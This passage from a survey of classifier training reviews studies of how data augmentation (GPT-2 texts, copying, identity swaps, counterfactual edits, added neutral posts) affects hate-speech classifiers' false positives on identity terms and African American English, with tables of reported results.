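- **Agreement:** more than 10,000 tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19
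- **Founta-2018:** with the hateful and abusive tweets merged into one class
- **OLID:** the offensive tweets that Welsh and Edwards also used
- **SBIC:** the Social Bias Inference Corpus, with 40,000 posts from Twitter, Reddit and Stormfront

Casula and Tonelli drew 500 or 2,000 posts from each dataset, half of them offensive, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them in four ways. Three included the label in the training text, as a tag, a sentence before the post, or a yes-or-no question after it. The fourth used a separate model for each class. Each setup generated 6,000 texts, and they added 2,000 of those that passed the usual classifier filter to the gold data. For the control, they instead added 2,000 copies of gold posts, divided equally between the classes. They repeated each experiment ten times.

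RoBERTa's macro-F1 on test posts from the same source was:

| Dataset | 500 posts, no augmentation | Copies | GPT-2, four setups | 2,000 posts, no augmentation | Copies | GPT-2, four setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.655 | 0.725 | 0.692–0.716 | 0.770 | 0.761 | 0.769–0.773 |
| Founta-2018 | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.909–0.913 | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.910–0.915 |
| SBIC | 0.746 | 0.780 | 0.762–0.771 | 0.813 | 0.810 | 0.811–0.814 |
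| OLID | 0.797 | 0.865 | 0.838–0.855 | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.891–0.897 |

(For OLID, the test posts come from SOLID, a later dataset with the same labelling rules. The GPT-2 results use a filter threshold of 0.5. A stricter threshold of 0.7, which the researchers tried only with 2,000 posts, made little difference.)

With 500 posts, copying beat all four GPT-2 setups on every dataset except Founta-2018. Casula and Tonelli also tested each classifier on the other three datasets. Across all 16 combinations of training and test data, copying scored highest in ten and tied for highest in one, even though each comparison included four GPT-2 setups. BERT gave similar results.

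Training length probably explains much of this. The researchers held back a fifth of the 500 posts for validation and trained every classifier for three epochs. The classifier without augmentation therefore trained for about 39 steps, while the augmented ones trained for about 225. Copying both classes equally is much like training for 18 epochs instead of three, so the researchers may have stopped training the unaugmented classifier too early.

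With 2,000 posts, no augmentation method helped much. Copying lowered macro-F1 in 13 of the 16 combinations, by at most two points, and GPT-2's texts usually did slightly better than copies. Casula and Tonelli conclude that augmentation with GPT-2 is too unreliable to recommend for this task.

### Words that became signs of offence

Casula and Tonelli also used pointwise mutual information to rank words by how strongly they were associated with the offensive class. This measure compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. They then compared the ranking in the gold posts with the ranking in the augmented or generated data.

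Several identity terms moved up the ranking, mainly in SBIC. With 500 gold posts and a separate GPT-2 for each class, "woman" rose from 30th place to second and "gay" from 15th to ninth. With 2,000 posts and the label in a sentence, "jews" rose from 13th to fifth. In OLID, "women" rose from 98th to 11th. Casula and Tonelli suspect that GPT-2 had learned some of these associations before they fine-tuned it.

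However, no such identity term entered the top 11 for Agreement or Founta-2018. In SBIC, "black" was already the word most typical of offence in the gold posts, and with 500 posts "jew" dropped out of the top 11 under every setup. A swear word made the largest jump, from below 10,000th place to fourth. This could be useful, since the word is common in offensive posts.

A word's change in rank also doesn't show how often GPT-2 used it, so we can't tell from the lists whether "woman" appeared twice as often as in real offensive posts or only slightly more often. The lists don't prove that a classifier learned the association either; HateCheck gives more direct evidence.

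### What happened on HateCheck

Four of HateCheck's harmless groups of cases are most relevant here. Two contain neutral and positive statements about groups. Another has slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, and the last has homonyms, words that are slurs in one sense and harmless in another. The share of cases that RoBERTa got right, in per cent, was:

| Harmless cases | Training data | 500 posts, no augmentation | Copies | GPT-2 | 2,000 posts, no augmentation | Copies | GPT-2 |
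|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms of slurs | Agreement | 74 | 55 | 59–63 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| | Founta-2018 | 64 | 54 | 50–53 | 46 | 49 | 45–47 |
| | SBIC | 53 | 50 | 47–53 | 51 | 47 | 43–48 |
| | OLID | 67 | 48 | 47–58 | 49 | 46 | 42–48 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Agreement | 28 | 24 | 24–26 | 22 | 23 | 22–23 |
| | Founta-2018 | 22 | 18 | 19–20 | 14 | 14 | 13–15 |
| | SBIC | 33 | 21 | 26–33 | 21 | 24 | 15–23 |
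| | OLID | 34 | 23 | 17–29 | 19 | 18 | 18–19 |
| Neutral statements about groups | Agreement | 98 | 98 | 98–99 | 99 | 96 | 97–99 |
| | Founta-2018 | 100 | 88 | 92–96 | 82 | 78 | 75–85 |
| | SBIC | 37 | 36 | 35–44 | 52 | 36 | 33–50 |
| | OLID | 96 | 88 | 86–94 | 86 | 77 | 71–82 |

With 500 gold posts, accuracy on homonyms and reclaimed slurs fell in 38 of 40 comparisons. The other two, both on SBIC with label tags, showed no change. Half of the training posts were offensive in every condition, so a change in class balance can't explain the fall. Copies name groups about as often as the originals do, so extra mentions can't explain the fall with copying either. The remaining explanation for copying is repetition, or equivalently the longer training.

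The classifiers also became worse at using context. HateCheck includes harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as a promise never to hurt any woman. After training on Founta-2018, RoBERTa got 76% of these right without augmentation, 34% with copies and between 42% and 63% with texts generated by GPT-2. Casula and Tonelli conclude that augmentation led the classifiers to rely too much on slurs and identity terms.

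But part of the fall may be ordinary learning. A classifier flags little early in training, so it makes few mistakes on harmless cases. Without augmentation, the Founta-2018 classifier got every neutral statement right but found 38% of direct threats. With copies, it found 73% of the threats and got 88% of the neutral statements right. The same thing happened when the researchers used more real posts. With 2,000 posts and no augmentation, accuracy was 14% to 22% on reclaimed slurs and 22% on negated hate for Founta-2018. Accuracy on slurs was stable with 2,000 posts largely because it was already low.

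The results for identity terms are more worrying with 2,000 posts. On SBIC and OLID, copying and all four GPT-2 setups lowered accuracy on both neutral and positive statements in all 20 comparisons. On SBIC, going from 500 to 2,000 real posts had raised accuracy on neutral statements from 37% to 52%, but copying lowered it to 36%. Copying also lowered accuracy on positive statements from 37% to 22%, while the share of direct threats that the classifier found rose only from 95% to 97%.

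GPT-2's texts did less damage than copies in 12 of the 16 comparisons on these two datasets, even though words such as "woman" ranked higher. Extra mentions of such words may have done some harm, but there was little sign in this experiment of harm beyond that caused by repetition.

None of these comparisons uses matched thresholds, so the augmented classifiers may have ranked the cases about as well as those trained without augmentation and just flagged more of them. A developer who keeps the default threshold gets the extra false positives either way.

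HateCheck has only 30 homonym cases, so one case changes the accuracy on them by more than three points. The classifiers had also learned to detect offensive language, a broader category than hate speech. Casula (2024) points out in *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* that Founta-2018 and OLID label profanity as offensive even when HateCheck labels it as harmless. This conflict should matter much less for neutral statements about a group, which are harmless under either definition.

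### African American English

A classifier can also penalise people for writing in a particular dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). All of the classifiers assigned tweets in African American English to classes such as hate speech or harassment significantly more often than tweets in Standard American English.

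Part of the problem lies in the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts experiments by Sap and colleagues, whose classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. Augmentation multiplies any such labelling mistakes, since copies or paraphrases of a mislabelled tweet will usually carry the same wrong label.

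Changing the share of hateful examples affects predictions for dialects in the same way as for identity terms. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that 21% of the tweets in African American English in Founta-2018 are labeled hateful, compared with 4% of those in Standard American English. If a developer copied hateful tweets until they made up half of the dataset, about 84% of the tweets in African American English would be labeled hateful, compared with slightly under half of the rest. The dialect would then be enough to push a tweet over the default threshold when its other features give little evidence either way.

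The risk of bias also depends on which class the developer enlarges. In Davidson-2017, annotators labelled 4% of tweets in African American English as hateful, compared with 6% in Standard American English, so copying the hateful tweets should not strengthen the link between the dialect and the hateful class. But they labelled 98% of tweets in African American English as hateful or offensive, compared with 80% in Standard American English. A classifier trained with those two classes merged would have almost no examples of the dialect labelled harmless.

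Iftimie and Zinn (2025), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, measured false positives by dialect after changing the make-up of the training set. They deleted tweets from Founta-2018 to give the two dialects equal weight. In one version, each dialect kept roughly its original class shares. In the other, the class shares were the same for both. The false positive rates, here the percentage of tweets that RoBERTa wrongly put in each class, were:

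| | Wrongly labelled abusive | Wrongly labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| African American English, original class shares | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| White-aligned English, original class shares | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| African American English, equal class shares | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| White-aligned English, equal class shares | 4.9 | 2.3 |

Equalizing the class shares reversed the gap for the hateful class but did not narrow the larger gap for the abusive class. Overall accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.7%. Iftimie and Zinn wrote the report in 2020 but posted it in 2025. Their experiment involved no synthetic text, but it suggests that changing the training set can move false positives from one dialect or class to another without an overall improvement.

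Another option is adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for representations that reveal the dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) report that it substantially reduced false positives on African American English with little loss of performance. Iftimie and Zinn got much weaker results. With equal class shares, adversarial training lowered the abusive rate for African American English from 10.7 to 8.6 but raised the hateful rate from 1.5 to 4.4 or 3.4, depending on the method.

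No published experiment seems to have measured false positives on African American English before and after adding synthetic text. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion detection, shows that an average can hide large differences. One model wrongly detected emotions in 25% of cases when a text had few features of the dialect, and in 60% when it had many. The best models also made more false predictions of anger and disgust on texts in the dialect, and fewer of joy.

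Researchers usually infer dialect from the text with another model, and the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes this as difficult and contested. The cut-off they choose determines which tweets count as a given dialect. The dialect shares for Founta-2018 above come from only 1,265 tweets, those that a model gave at least a 60% probability of being African American English. Iftimie and Zinn instead assigned every tweet to the more likely of two dialects.

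### Few studies count false positives by group

Few studies, even from 2025 and 2026, report false positive rates by group before and after augmentation. Many give no results by group, and others, such as the follow-up by Casula and Tonelli, report only F1, which can hide an increase in false positives.

The gap extends beyond augmentation. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy's review covering 2017 to 2025, as summarised by Vergani, found that only about a third of studies fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. Such an analysis need not include false positive rates by group, so probably fewer studies would reveal identity-linked false positives.

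*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to compare results before and after augmentation. The researchers started with 2,649 posts containing a term for a social group, such as "Moroccan". They replaced these terms with others and kept the labels, using four methods that produced between 15,175 and 49,104 new posts. They then trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT.

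With the original posts, BERTje put 28% of the harmless posts in one of the other three classes, which range from inappropriate to violent. With the new posts, it misclassified only 16% to 19% of them. Harmless posts made up 38% of the original data and between 32% and 38% of the new data, so the improvement can't come from a larger share of harmless examples. Bauer and colleagues also report better average scores on two kinds of fairness measure. One compares predictions for sentences that differ only in the group they name, and the other compares error rates and flagging rates between groups.

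But the classifier's recall on offensive posts also fell, from 91% to about 80%. It may depend less on group names, or it may just be less likely to label any post offensive. The study has no control trained on copied examples, so longer training could also have contributed.

A count of false positives by group can mislead if the test posts differ between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that the differences between groups largely disappeared on the 96 harmless HateCheck templates that exist in the same form for all seven groups. The apparent gaps on the full suite came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. A developer who compares groups before and after augmentation should therefore use the same sentences for each group and count the 81 reclaimed-slur cases separately.

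## Neutral and counterfactual examples as a remedy

To reduce false positives linked to mentions of an identity group, developers can add ordinary posts that name the group to the harmless class. They can also edit existing posts, either by changing the group and keeping the label, or by changing what makes a post hateful so that its label becomes harmless.

### Adding harmless text with identity terms

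In the earlier example, "Muslim" occurs in 60 of 700 hateful posts but only 40 of 9,300 harmless ones. Adding x harmless posts with the word makes it equally common in both classes when

(40 + x) / (9,300 + x) = 60 / 700,

which gives x ≈ 830. The hateful share of posts with the word then falls from 60% to 6.5%, the same as in the whole training set. If the hateful class also gains synthetic posts that mention Muslims twice as often as the real ones do, the developer needs about 1,790 harmless posts instead. It is therefore best to count the word after augmenting the hateful class.

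The remedy can make hateful posts harder to detect, because real hateful posts do name groups more often than harmless ones. If the 830 new posts otherwise resemble the 40 real ones, the odds rule divides the odds of every post with the word by about 22. A hateful post about Muslims that scored 90% would then score 29%. This has the same effect as raising the threshold from 50% to 96% only for posts with the word. A real network may do better, since the new posts also give it hundreds of contexts in which people mention Muslims harmlessly.

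Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tested this remedy at Jigsaw on 127,820 labelled Wikipedia comments. They listed 51 identity terms by hand and looked for those that were unusually common in toxic comments. "Gay", for example, appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For the terms with the largest imbalances, they added passages from Wikipedia articles until the toxic share of texts with the term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of text lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier, a convolutional neural network, was sensitive to length.

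In total they added 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the training set. Going by the rounded frequencies, "gay" alone would need roughly 3,000 of them. They assumed that encyclopedia text is harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%. As a control, they trained the same network with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages:

| | No added text | Random passages | Passages with identity terms |
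|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Spread of false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Spread of miss rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The template sentences insert each term into toxic and harmless phrases, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything". The spread adds up how far each term's error rate is from the overall rate. The totals are too large for a single model, so they presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, each term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 points on average before the remedy and 11 points afterwards.

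The random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the identity terms and not just from extra harmless text. A general shift in scores can't explain it either, because the researchers set each model's threshold where its false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal. But they measured differences between terms on artificial sentences, not how many harmless posts the classifier would flag on a real site.

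They also had no control that gave more weight to the harmless comments already containing the terms. In the example, counting each of the 40 harmless posts about 22 times would balance the word as well as adding 830 new posts. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that, on three datasets, weighting existing texts reduced bias about as much as adding or altering text. New text may therefore be unnecessary when the training set has enough harmless posts about a group, though a network could easily memorise as few as 40.

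Jigsaw later used the remedy in Perspective. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), bias around identity words was lower than in the first version but had not disappeared.

### Hateful and harmless statements about the same groups

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) balanced both classes from the start in *ToxiGen*. They had GPT-3 write about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements on each of 13 groups, 274,186 in total. For each group they collected toxic and harmless example sentences, and GPT-3 wrote more in the same style. A classifier can't get the label from a group's name, because each group has about as many toxic as harmless statements, or from crude language, because about 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swear words.

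For 14,174 of the statements, they also set a toxicity classifier against GPT-3. As GPT-3 wrote, the method ranked possible next words by

0.5 × log p + 0.5 × log q,

where p is the probability that GPT-3 gives to the word, and q is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class for the text so far. After toxic examples, this favours hate that looks harmless to the classifier. After harmless examples, it favours harmless text that looks toxic.

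The labels come from the examples in the prompt, not from people. In a check of statements written without the classifier, 95% of those meant to be harmless were harmless, but only 68% of those meant to be toxic were toxic. If that holds for the whole dataset, about a quarter of the statements that aren't clearly toxic are labeled "toxic". Training on these statements could teach the error that the dataset is supposed to correct. When the classifier was used, only 40% of the statements meant to be toxic were toxic.

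Even so, further training on *ToxiGen* improved two existing classifiers on three human-written datasets. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66, and a RoBERTa classifier's AUC rose by 0.05 to 0.09. But AUC measures only ranking, and Hartvigsen and colleagues give no false positive rates for posts with identity terms. They also didn't compare their data with an equally large set that wasn't balanced between groups.

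Users of *ToxiGen* can filter out statements with doubtful labels. For an audit of moderation on Twitch, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) kept only statements whose intended label matched a confident classifier score. This filter is sensible for an audit, but applying it to training data would remove many of the difficult statements that make the dataset useful.

### Swapping the group and keeping the label

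Identity swapping turns "My Muslim neighbours brought us dinner" into "My Christian neighbours brought us dinner" and keeps the label "harmless". If the developer swaps hateful posts too, both words end up with the same share of hateful posts, but they don't necessarily become neutral. Suppose "Muslim" occurs in 60 hateful and 40 harmless posts, and "Christian" in 10 hateful and 90 harmless posts. After the developer adds a swapped version of every post, each word occurs in 70 hateful and 130 harmless posts. The hateful share falls from 60% to 35% for "Muslim" but rises from 10% to 35% for "Christian".

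Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found a similar pattern with a convolutional network trained on Wikipedia comments. After they added swapped comments, the toxicity score of "Some people are gay" fell from 98% to 82%, and the score of "Some people are straight" rose from 2% to 11%. The average difference between the scores of swapped versions fell only from 0.140 to 0.127 on real harmless comments, and it rose from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless template sentences.

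Another method, logit pairing, worked much better. It adds a penalty to the training loss for every pair:

λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where g is the log-odds that the classifier gives to "toxic", x′ is the swapped version of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5, the difference on real harmless comments fell to 0.002, and both sentences scored 14%. The method helped much less with identity terms that Garg and colleagues had kept out of training, where the difference fell from 0.091 to 0.076.

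Overall AUC hardly changed, but the classifier missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, swapping the group could have changed the correct label. For example, "That's so gay" uses "gay" as an insult, while "That's so straight" doesn't insult anyone, and a classifier that has learned to treat the two words alike can't distinguish the two sentences.

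Stereotypes cause the same problem. A demand that Mexicans go back to their countries attacks people for their origin, but the same demand makes no sense about women. Linking Muslims to terrorism means something different from linking Canadians to it. Restricting the swaps to harmless posts is therefore safer, but a swap can still make a harmless post hateful, as when "black power" becomes "white power". The restriction also failed to protect the toxic comments in this experiment, because the network's internal representations of the identity terms became nearly the same.

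*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) keeps a sentence with a swapped group only if GPT-2 gives it at least as high a probability as the original. GPT-2 has learned common stereotypes, so a stereotypical sentence usually becomes less probable when another group is swapped in, and the filter removes it. In 500 posts where the original group was the most probable, the annotators picked that group from four options 75% of the time.

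They then trained BERT with logit pairing on posts from Gab and Stormfront. The spread below is the standard deviation of false positive rates across group names, measured on harmless *New York Times* sentences:

| | Gab, hate F1 | Gab, spread | Stormfront, hate F1 | Stormfront, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 73.3 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 11.5 |
| Group names masked | 71.2 | 2.5 | 70.9 | 8.3 |
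| All swaps of harmless posts | 70.0 | 7.7 | 77.6 | 5.0 |
| Swaps within a category, such as race | 62.1 | 0.2 | 80.3 | 9.8 |
| Swaps that pass the GPT-2 filter | 73.3 | 2.4 | 82.0 | 2.0 |

The filter gave the best combination on both datasets. But a small spread doesn't prove that a classifier has few false positives, since one that flags very little also has a small spread. This may explain the spread of 0.2 for swaps within a category on Gab, where F1 fell by 11 points. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022) reports less bias from the same kind of swap without a loss of performance, so the drop on Gab may not be typical.

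The more recent Dutch experiment by Bauer and colleagues included swaps chosen by sentence probability among its methods. False positives fell, but so did recall.

### Changing the text so that the label flips

A counterfactual example changes a text as little as possible so that its correct label flips. There are several ways to do this, shown here with invented sentences:

| Hateful original | Harmless version | What changed |
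|---|---|---|
| I hate Muslims | I hate Mondays | The group |
| I hate Muslims | I love Muslims | The emotion |
| I hate Muslims | I don't hate Muslims | A negation |

In the first pair, the word "Muslims" is the only difference between the hateful sentence and the harmless one, so the classifier learns to use the group's name to detect hate. In the other two pairs, the name appears in both sentences, so the classifier has to rely on the other words.

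Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether such pairs reduce false positives. They trained BERT on existing datasets for hate speech and sexism, with and without counterfactuals that people had written. In the hate speech set, about half of the training texts were counterfactuals, both hateful and harmless. In the sexism set a quarter were, all of them harmless. The tests used real posts that contain identity or gender terms, and HateCheck, with only the cases about women for sexism. Results in per cent, without and with counterfactuals:

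| | False positive rate | Hateful or sexist texts missed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts, hate speech | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 | 60 → 65 |
| Real posts, sexism | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 | 57 → 65 |
| HateCheck, hate speech | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 | 67 → 88 |
| HateCheck, sexism | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 | 49 → 53 |

Counterfactuals made the classifiers miss fewer harmful posts but flag more harmless ones, except for hate speech on HateCheck, where both types of error fell. With logistic regression, the false positive rate rose in all four tests.

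BERT found about 125 more hateful posts in the real hate speech data and flagged about 61 more harmless ones. This tradeoff looks good because 42% of the posts are hateful. If only 1% were hateful, the same rates would mean about 35 extra false flags for each extra hateful post found.

The exception on HateCheck is probably due to the kind of edit used in the counterfactuals. About 55% of the hate speech counterfactuals changed emotional words, and Sen and colleagues found that the errors that disappeared included positive statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". HateCheck contains many such short sentences. The false positive rate on real posts still rose, so a developer who tested only on HateCheck would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

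### Is it only a lower threshold?

Changes in class share explain little of the trade-off. Hateful texts made up 53% of the original hate speech training set and about half of the set with counterfactuals. The share of sexist texts in the sexism training set rose from 44% to 50%, which is like lowering the classification threshold from 0.5 to 0.44.

But a classifier can also start to flag more texts for other reasons, and the study has no comparison at equal false positive rates. A rough estimate is possible if the scores of each class follow bell curves of equal width:

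| Recall, in per cent | Without counterfactuals | Without counterfactuals, at a lower threshold (estimate) | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts, hate speech | 56 | 63 | 76 |
| Real posts, sexism | 36 | 62 | 67 |
| HateCheck, sexism | 43 | 60 | 59 |

The middle column shows estimates for the original classifier with its threshold lowered until its false positive rate matches that of the classifier trained with counterfactuals. By this estimate, a lower threshold could account for about a third of the recall gain on real hate speech posts, most of the gain on real sexist posts, and all of the gain on HateCheck's cases about women. Both kinds of error fell on HateCheck's hate speech cases, so the ranking must have improved there.

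The type of edit has an effect that a change in threshold can't explain. Sen and colleagues trained further classifiers on data in which 20% of the texts were counterfactuals, using only edits to group or gender terms, only other edits, or equal numbers of both. On HateCheck, BERT had the highest false positive rate with group edits, for both hate speech and sexism. The comparison is clearest for logistic regression, tested on posts with gender terms from the same source as the sexism training data. It missed 27% or 28% of sexist posts with every type of edit, but its false positive rate was 35% with group edits, 23% with other edits and 25% with the mixture.

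Mixing the edits probably helps because hate speech needs both a target and an attack. From group edits, the classifier learns that "I hate Mondays" isn't hate speech, and from the other edits it learns that naming a group isn't enough. For hate speech on HateCheck, the mixture produced fewer false positives than group edits alone, without reducing F1.

### Can a language model write the counterfactuals?

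People write good counterfactuals, but slowly. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with those of ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to write counterfactuals. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data and tested it on several datasets it had not been trained on. For hate speech, training with human edits gave the highest macro-F1 of any trained classifier. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best. ChatGPT's edits were the best of the three automated methods.

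The main problem was that the edits often failed to flip the label. Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a generalisation about the sexes. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits per method for each task. ChatGPT failed to flip the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. For the other two models combined, the rates work out to about 79% and 84%. The training set still gave all of these texts the opposite label from the original.

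ChatGPT also changed far more of each text, averaging 14.5 words or word pieces per hate speech edit compared with 6.7 for people, so its versions were less useful as close contrasts. It often removed identity terms, which leaves fewer harmless examples that contain them. When making harmless texts hateful, people and models often added a group's name, and RoBERTa learned these texts especially easily. Sen and colleagues warn that this could strengthen the link between identity terms and hate. But their main results are F1 scores, which don't show how much false positives rose. The ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5, and newer models may flip labels more reliably, but someone should still check a sample before training.

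### Wrong labels and the limits of automated debiasing

A classifier can still be biased after the words in its training set are balanced. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds of automated debiasing on Founta-2018 with RoBERTa-large. The first trains the classifier alongside a second model that receives only the suspect features, such as swear words, so that the classifier is less likely to learn them. The second keeps only a third of the tweets for training, chosen by how easily a model learns them.

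| Training data or method | False positive rate, tweets with neutral identity terms | F1, all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 10.2 | 92.3 |
| Second model for swear words | 14.0 | 85.6 |
| Random third | 9.3 | 92.2 |
| Hardest third | 6.3 | 92.6 |
| Easiest third | 5.9 | 91.9 |

Keeping only the hardest tweets reduced false positives without new text or loss of F1, a better result than the paper's pessimistic conclusion suggests. But keeping only the easiest tweets gave an even lower false positive rate, even though identity terms were more strongly linked to toxicity in that subset than in the full dataset. The link between a word and a label in the data therefore doesn't reliably predict how a classifier will behave, so a developer who adds 830 harmless posts still has to test the classifier afterward.

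Dialect bias was harder to correct. The false positive rate on tweets in African American English was 16.8% after training on all the data and 13.7% after training on the hardest third. Zhou and colleagues then tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3 translate toxic tweets from African American English into white-aligned English, and relabelled the original as harmless if a classifier found the translation harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. The false positive rate fell to 12.7%, and F1 fell to 91.6.

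They concluded that correcting the labels works better than debiasing a model trained on biased ones. The lead over the hardest third is only one point, and the test labels may contain the same bias, so the evidence is only suggestive. They also warn against using GPT-3's translations in practice, because its training data probably contained little African American English. Still, neither neutral posts nor counterfactuals would correct the label on a harmless tweet that annotators had marked toxic, and an identity swap that keeps the label would repeat the mistake.

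### Swaps as a test of current models

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* uses identity swaps to test four language models from 2026, without retraining them. Differences between groups in false positives mostly disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group named, but differences in misses did not. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, they often described a sentence such as "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, while Hy4 called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. More neutral sentences about groups would address the differences in false positives, which are the smaller problem for these models.

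HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding the definition to the prompt reduced the gaps only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points with the definition in the prompt.
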